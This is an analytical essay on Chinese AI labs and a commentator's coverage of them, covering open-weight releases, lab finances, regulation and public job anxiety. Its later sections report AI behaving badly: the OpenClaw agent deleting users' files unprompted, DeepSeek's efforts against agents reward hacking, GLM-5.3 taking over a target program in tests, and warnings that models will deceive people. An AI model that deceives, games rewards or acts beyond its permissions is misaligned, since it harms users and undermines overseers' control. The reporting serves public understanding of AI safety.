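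K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, also did well. On 23 October it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53.

American labs pulled ahead again in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's combined index of AI capabilities, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record, and Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. If K3.1 Pro was level with GPT-6 Astra, as the other index suggests, Moonshot went from near the front to about four months behind in a few weeks. So Peng's figure was too low in April, too high in July and about right again in November.

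### Lin's departure and Peng's forecast

Chinese labs got this close while giving most of their models away. In March 2026, after Lin resigned from Alibaba, Peng began to doubt that they would continue to do so. Peng regarded Lin, who was 32 and Alibaba's youngest executive at his level, as the face of Chinese open-source AI.

Peng's account in Recode China AI begins with Alibaba's reorganisation of Qwen, which had worked like a start-up, with one team handling a model from beginning to end. Alibaba was dividing it into separate teams for initial training, later training, text, and images and other media, which would have left Lin with less to manage. It had also hired Zhou Hao from Google DeepMind to lead later training, and Lin reportedly didn't take this well. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) also suspected that the reorganisation set off the resignation, but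 he couldn't confirm it.

The shortage of compute was another grievance. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, apologised to staff for poor communication about it, and Peng expected the shortage to get worse as the Qwen app grew. He compares Lin with Ilya Sutskever, who, Peng says, left OpenAI because he couldn't get enough compute.

Peng attributes both problems to commercial pressure on Qwen, which open releases do little to relieve. He therefore predicted that Alibaba would not close its models immediately but would "almost certainly" invest less in open ones, and that other labs would follow its example. DeepSeek would be the strongest check on this shift, because a weaker lab would gain nothing by charging for a closed model if DeepSeek kept giving away good ones.

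Recent history supports that second part. Moonshot kept Kimi closed until DeepSeek's success, then opened it. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* found that nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, and that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. The argument is weakest on DeepSeek's finances. Peng calls the company "well-funded", but *DeepSeek-V4*, ChinaTalk's article on the April release, mentions its lack of a path to profit and quotes a Qwen employee who thought "the golden age of nonprofit AI development is over".

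### The big companies

ByteDance is the best example in support of Peng's worry. In June 2025, he published an article whose headline said the company was "quietly" building an AI empire and whose subtitle called AI a battle it must win. AI Proem's *ByteDance's AI Legacy and Strategy* draws on that article to describe the company's slow start. ByteDance released its first large language model, Skylark, in mid-2023, and its Doubao chatbot had only 1.3 million daily users by that November.

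By late 2025 ByteDance's Doubao had 157 million monthly users and was China's most-used AI app. Peng told Gordon (2025), in *China's ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*, that ByteDance was probably the only Chinese company succeeding with both consumers and businesses. Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026) attributes ByteDance's lead to heavy spending on computing, recruitment of top researchers, and users brought in from its other apps, such as Douyin, the Chinese TikTok.

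Fortune (2026) points out that ByteDance did this while keeping its models largely proprietary. Alibaba released open models and won developers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East. Even Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Qwen. But Peng reports that ByteDance was taking business from Alibaba's AI cloud, and Doubao reached 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday despite Alibaba's campaign for its Qwen app.

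Popularity doesn't guarantee income for ByteDance either. Doubao lost 6 million monthly users when it added a paid tier, according to a Chinese report summarised in ChinAI's *Around the Horn*.

Baidu went in the other direction, at least for a while. It had kept its Ernie models closed, then announced in February 2025 that it would open ERNIE 4.5. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said DeepSeek had taught the company that opening a model speeds up its adoption (Li, 2025, *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5*). The Decoder called the release, under a permissive licence, "a major reversal".

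But Baidu made its next flagship, ERNIE 5, proprietary, as *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* reports. Peng seems to have missed this, because in his February 2026 essay he cites ERNIE 5.0 and ByteDance's Seed2.0 as evidence that open-weight models could now handle images.

### The start-ups' money

The smaller labs can less easily afford to give their models away. Z.ai, then still called Zhipu, lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025). It then sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That is about HK$4.3 billion, enough to cover roughly ten months of losses at the same rate.

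Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax's shares rose 80% on the first day, and the company was soon worth about $14 billion, compared with about $9 billion for Zhipu, according to Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu's stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China's AI ambitions*. By June both were seeking second listings on the mainland to help pay for computing power and training, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). By July Zhipu was worth about six times as much as MiniMax.

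Peng's February essay discusses these finances only for Z.ai. Days after releasing GLM-5, the company raised the price of its coding subscription by 30%, and its shares rose more than 40% in one day. He took this as a sign that Z.ai understood how many tokens working agents would consume, and he was probably right. KrASIA's *Inside Z.ai's turnaround after falling behind in enterprise AI* describes coding as central to the company's recovery. It also cites people familiar with the finances who say Z.ai had become the largest Chinese model developer by annual recurring revenue.

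Baichuan did much worse. It lost a co-founder in December 2024 and then, according to The Wire China's *Baichuan's Big Pivot* (2025), changed its leadership and strategy in early 2025. None of Peng's twelve headlines from January to June 2025 mentions the company.

### Whether openness pays, and who has stayed open

Z.ai's revenue complicates Peng's claim that open source "doesn't pay the bills", since its best-known models are open. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) explains how this can work. Most customers don't want to buy chips and maintain a huge model, so they pay someone to run it for them. Open weights also let foreign cloud companies serve foreign users, so a Chinese lab needs fewer chips of its own. Chip supply was a problem for Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according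 to Scientific American.

But when another company hosts the model, that company gets the money, so Moonshot changed its licence. Anyone selling access to K3 as a service must now reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Seven providers were offering K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price.

Willison's log shows plenty of open releases since Peng's forecast. The table adds DeepSeek's September model to his entries, which run to 23 November.

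| Lab | Weights released or committed | Held back or promised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (April), updates to both (July–August), V4.1-Flash (September) | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-27B (spring), Qwen3.8-Max (July), two smaller Qwen3.8 models (August) | Qwen3.7-Max, withheld in May |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July) | K3.1 Pro, promised by 4 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.4, promised without a date |
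| Tencent | Hy3 (July), Hy4 Preview (August) | – |

Peng looked right about Alibaba in May, when the company kept its best model closed. Two months later, it decided to open Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba may still be spending less on open models than it would have under Lin, but its releases don't suggest that it is retreating from them.

DeepSeek did keep releasing its models, as Peng hoped, but it probably wasn't the only check on other labs closing theirs. Alibaba's reversal came within days of Moonshot's promise to release K3. The technology analyst Ben Thompson suggests another cause, a recent speech in which Xi Jinping urged the country to encourage open source. Peng had considered only commercial pressure in his forecast.

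He also treated the choice as one between open and closed, but the labs have found options in between, such as the K3 licence and selling a model before releasing its weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights three days after subscribers got the model. Moonshot waited about ten days with K3 and planned to wait twelve with K3.1 Pro. For GLM-5.4, Z.ai said only that the weights would follow once it had finished "necessary safety hardening".

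## What he reports on regulation, safety and public worry

In mid-March 2026 Peng published a post titled "AI Anxiety Is Spreading Among People in China". He begins with the reputation people in China have for optimism about AI. He writes that in a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.

StratNews Global attributes the point about optimism and the survey figures to Peng, but not its account of the anxiety. On WeChat, China's main messaging app, the search index for "AI anxiety" climbed steeply from mid-February and peaked above 2 million on 10 March, during a craze for OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. People seem to have been afraid mostly of falling behind. The article mentions a technology blogger who spent the New Year holiday with that fear, and observes that people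 who rush from tool to tool often master none of them.

In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), more than 40% of respondents in China said AI had increased their workload, stress and pressure, and 86% wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation. KPMG also gives 69% as the share who think current safeguards are sufficient. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have attached the number to the wrong question. Either way, respondents were optimistic, since only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

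Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* offers a way to reconcile the two moods. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and their optimism and fear can look the same from outside. A count of OpenClaw users would not distinguish enthusiasts from people who installed it because they expected to lose their jobs without it. Sixth Tone's *The Enthusiasm and Anxiety Behind China's OpenClaw Craze* found some users who enjoyed the convenience and others who only wanted to keep up.

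Peng was right to pick public worry about AI as a subject. Semafor reported that by July, OpenClaw had lost its appeal after users found that it could delete files unprompted, but the fear that AI would make human skills worthless had grown. WeChat users were sharing a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "you're going to lose your job to someone who uses AI".

### Jobs and the official response

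Matt Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, calls Peng's post "a good piece" and adds the government's perspective. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, asked about a dozen influential Chinese AI policy people to rank seven risks. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. He warns that the samples are tiny and unscientific, but the large rise fits the official documents he quotes.

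He traces the change partly to Wuhan, where Baidu, Peng's former employer, began rolling out robotaxis in 2024. A local taxi company complained in a public letter that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the phrase spread online after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking cars and cancelling them, though he could find no record of it. Several people in Chinese AI policy told him independently that the episode had changed official thinking.

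In 2025 the Chinese government called for assessments of AI's risk to employment in its "AI+" plan, which promotes AI across the economy. A voluntary national standard then explained how to do them. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised measures on AI and jobs, but two months later Sheehan had seen nothing concrete.

The most practical response so far has come through labour law. A Chinese employer may end a contract if the objective circumstances behind it have materially changed, and one company argued that AI's ability to do a worker's job was such a change. A Beijing arbitrator rejected this argument. The state news agency Xinhua explained that the change must be unforeseeable and outside both sides' control, whereas a company chooses to adopt AI and so must bear the risk. By August, courts were also siding with workers, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with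 workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

Sheehan thinks the authorities want to slow the transition and gain time. He doubts that retraining, which state media usually recommend, will be enough, and notes that Xi Jinping has spoken strongly against generous welfare.

A month before the anxiety post, in his essay on the February models, Peng welcomed agents that can "replace portions of employee workflows" as good business for labs such as Z.ai. If courts stop companies from dismissing workers whose work an agent has taken over, those companies save less by buying the agent. Peng doesn't consider that limit on demand in the essay.

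### The rules, and how little he says about them

Peng's view of Chinese AI regulation is hard to find. None of the twelve headlines in Recode China AI's archive for January to June 2025 mentions a Chinese AI rule, and he discusses none in his two long essays about models, published in early 2026. He may have covered the main rules in his digests, since the most important one dates from 2023. But people who read only the essays will need another source on regulation.

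The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) put them into English in *Translation* and drew attention to the new demands on training data and the accuracy of what models produce. Before offering a service to the public, a company would have had to report a security assessment to the regulator and file details of its algorithms. It would also have had to make users register under their real names.

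The final Interim Measures, issued that July, were much milder. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) compares them with the draft. The regulator dropped real-name registration and limited the assessment and filing requirements to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise society. It also exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On that reading, the rules cover a chatbot such as Doubao but not MiniMax's use of M2.5 for its own office work, which Peng found striking.

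Providers still have to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing content that, for instance, incites subversion or damages the country's image. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules, which is probably one reason Apple chose Alibaba and Baidu as its AI partners in China.

Jia and Wang noticed that the final text no longer explicitly required companies to complete the filing before launch. In practice, companies still needed permission first. TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reports that Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, after filing its algorithms and getting approval. TechNode took the approvals as a sign that Beijing was softening. Sheehan argues that the regulator adjusted because, after ChatGPT, China's leaders cared more about catching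 up than about control. That decision is part of why the labs Peng describes could move fast, since a stricter rule could have held them back before the chip shortage did.

The rules on labelling took longer to settle. Sheehan traces them to a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which the authorities barely enforced and then refined over four years. Since 1 September 2025, companies have had to put both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated material, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

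The December 2025 draft concerned AI that behaves like a person and engages users emotionally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as an attempt to prevent addiction and other psychological harm, and as a large step beyond the earlier focus on controlling content. An important question was whether it would apply only to AI companions or to almost every chatbot. Companies like MiniMax, whose Talkie app lets people talk to AI characters, have the most at stake.

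Chen He, whose analysis appears in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, expected the final AI companion regulations to differ considerably from the draft, as happened in 2023. One disputed point was whether companies could train on users' conversations by default or would have to ask first. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* now lists human-like AI services as an area China regulates.

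### Safety in the model reviews

In his Recode China AI essay on the four February models, Peng doesn't mention misuse, loss of control, or tests for either. He says of the rush of releases that he hopes "this pace of progress continues". He also leaves these subjects out of his essay on DeepSeek V4, but that omission is more understandable because he was predicting what an unreleased model would look like and there were no safety results for him to report.

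Peng's two essays show that he could judge a model the best of its kind without asking what it might do in the wrong hands or on its own, though two essays are not enough to show that he thinks the risks are small. This would be a modest omission for a chatbot, but he was recommending these models largely as agents. He also passed on MiniMax's claims about handing its own work to M2.5 without asking what happens when the model gets a task wrong. Within weeks, OpenClaw made mistakes of this kind and deleted users' files.

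He would have had Chinese reports to draw on, of the kind his readers need someone to read for them. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body linked to the industry ministry, assessed the security of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, an English newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

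### Whether he reflects the labs or misses a debate

A fair defence of Peng is that he writes about Chinese companies, and extreme risks have not been their main concern. CAICT found that foreign safety tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference likewise contrasts Chinese concerns with a Western debate about existential risk from superintelligence. On this view, Peng would have been importing a foreign preoccupation if he had devoted much of an essay to loss of control.

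That defence understates how much Chinese scientists and officials have said about these risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the interest to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It led to the founding in February 2025 of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other governments' safety institutes. Andrew Yao, one of its leaders and perhaps China's most eminent computer scientist, warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks. Yi Zeng, another leader, told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes both men. MIRI, an American institute that fears superintelligence will kill everyone, has an obvious interest in finding Chinese allies, but both men's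 statements are clear.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo that April, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a state-affiliated think-tank spoke there about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Peng was willing to publish Chinese criticism of Chinese AI, since he had written up Song-Chun Zhu's complaints a few months earlier.

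It is less clear how much of this reached the labs. Several Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Longterm Wiki says these largely mirror promises made by companies elsewhere, and asks whether the new safety association is a serious national commitment or "mostly talk". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) also reported that plans for technical standards early that year included frontier risks. A commitment or a plan requires little of a company, so it was reasonable, if incurious, for Peng to treat safety as marginal to these companies' work in his February essay.

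It became much less reasonable during 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that year's *State of AI Safety in China* report in July, and its headlines over the following months describe changes inside the companies Peng covers. ByteDance set up a safety department, and DeepSeek was working to stop agents from reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating. Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. By September, the regulator had also raised loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats.

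In May, Concordia AI reported from its own risk monitoring that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

Peng could not have known in March that the regulator would later address loss of control, but Yao and Zheng had already been warning publicly about such risks for most of a year.

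The omission also weakens his forecast about open models, because he didn't consider that labs might hold back their weights for safety reasons. A lab can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, and GLM-5.3 took over a target program in some of Anthropic's tests. By September, Concordia AI was asking in a headline whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models.

Beijing has since introduced its own AI export controls. When restrictions were still a rumour, the contributor to DigiChina's forum couldn't tell whether the motive was fear of misaligned models or of leaking technology to foreigners. Concordia AI concluded in October that the new controls were "not the end of open weight".
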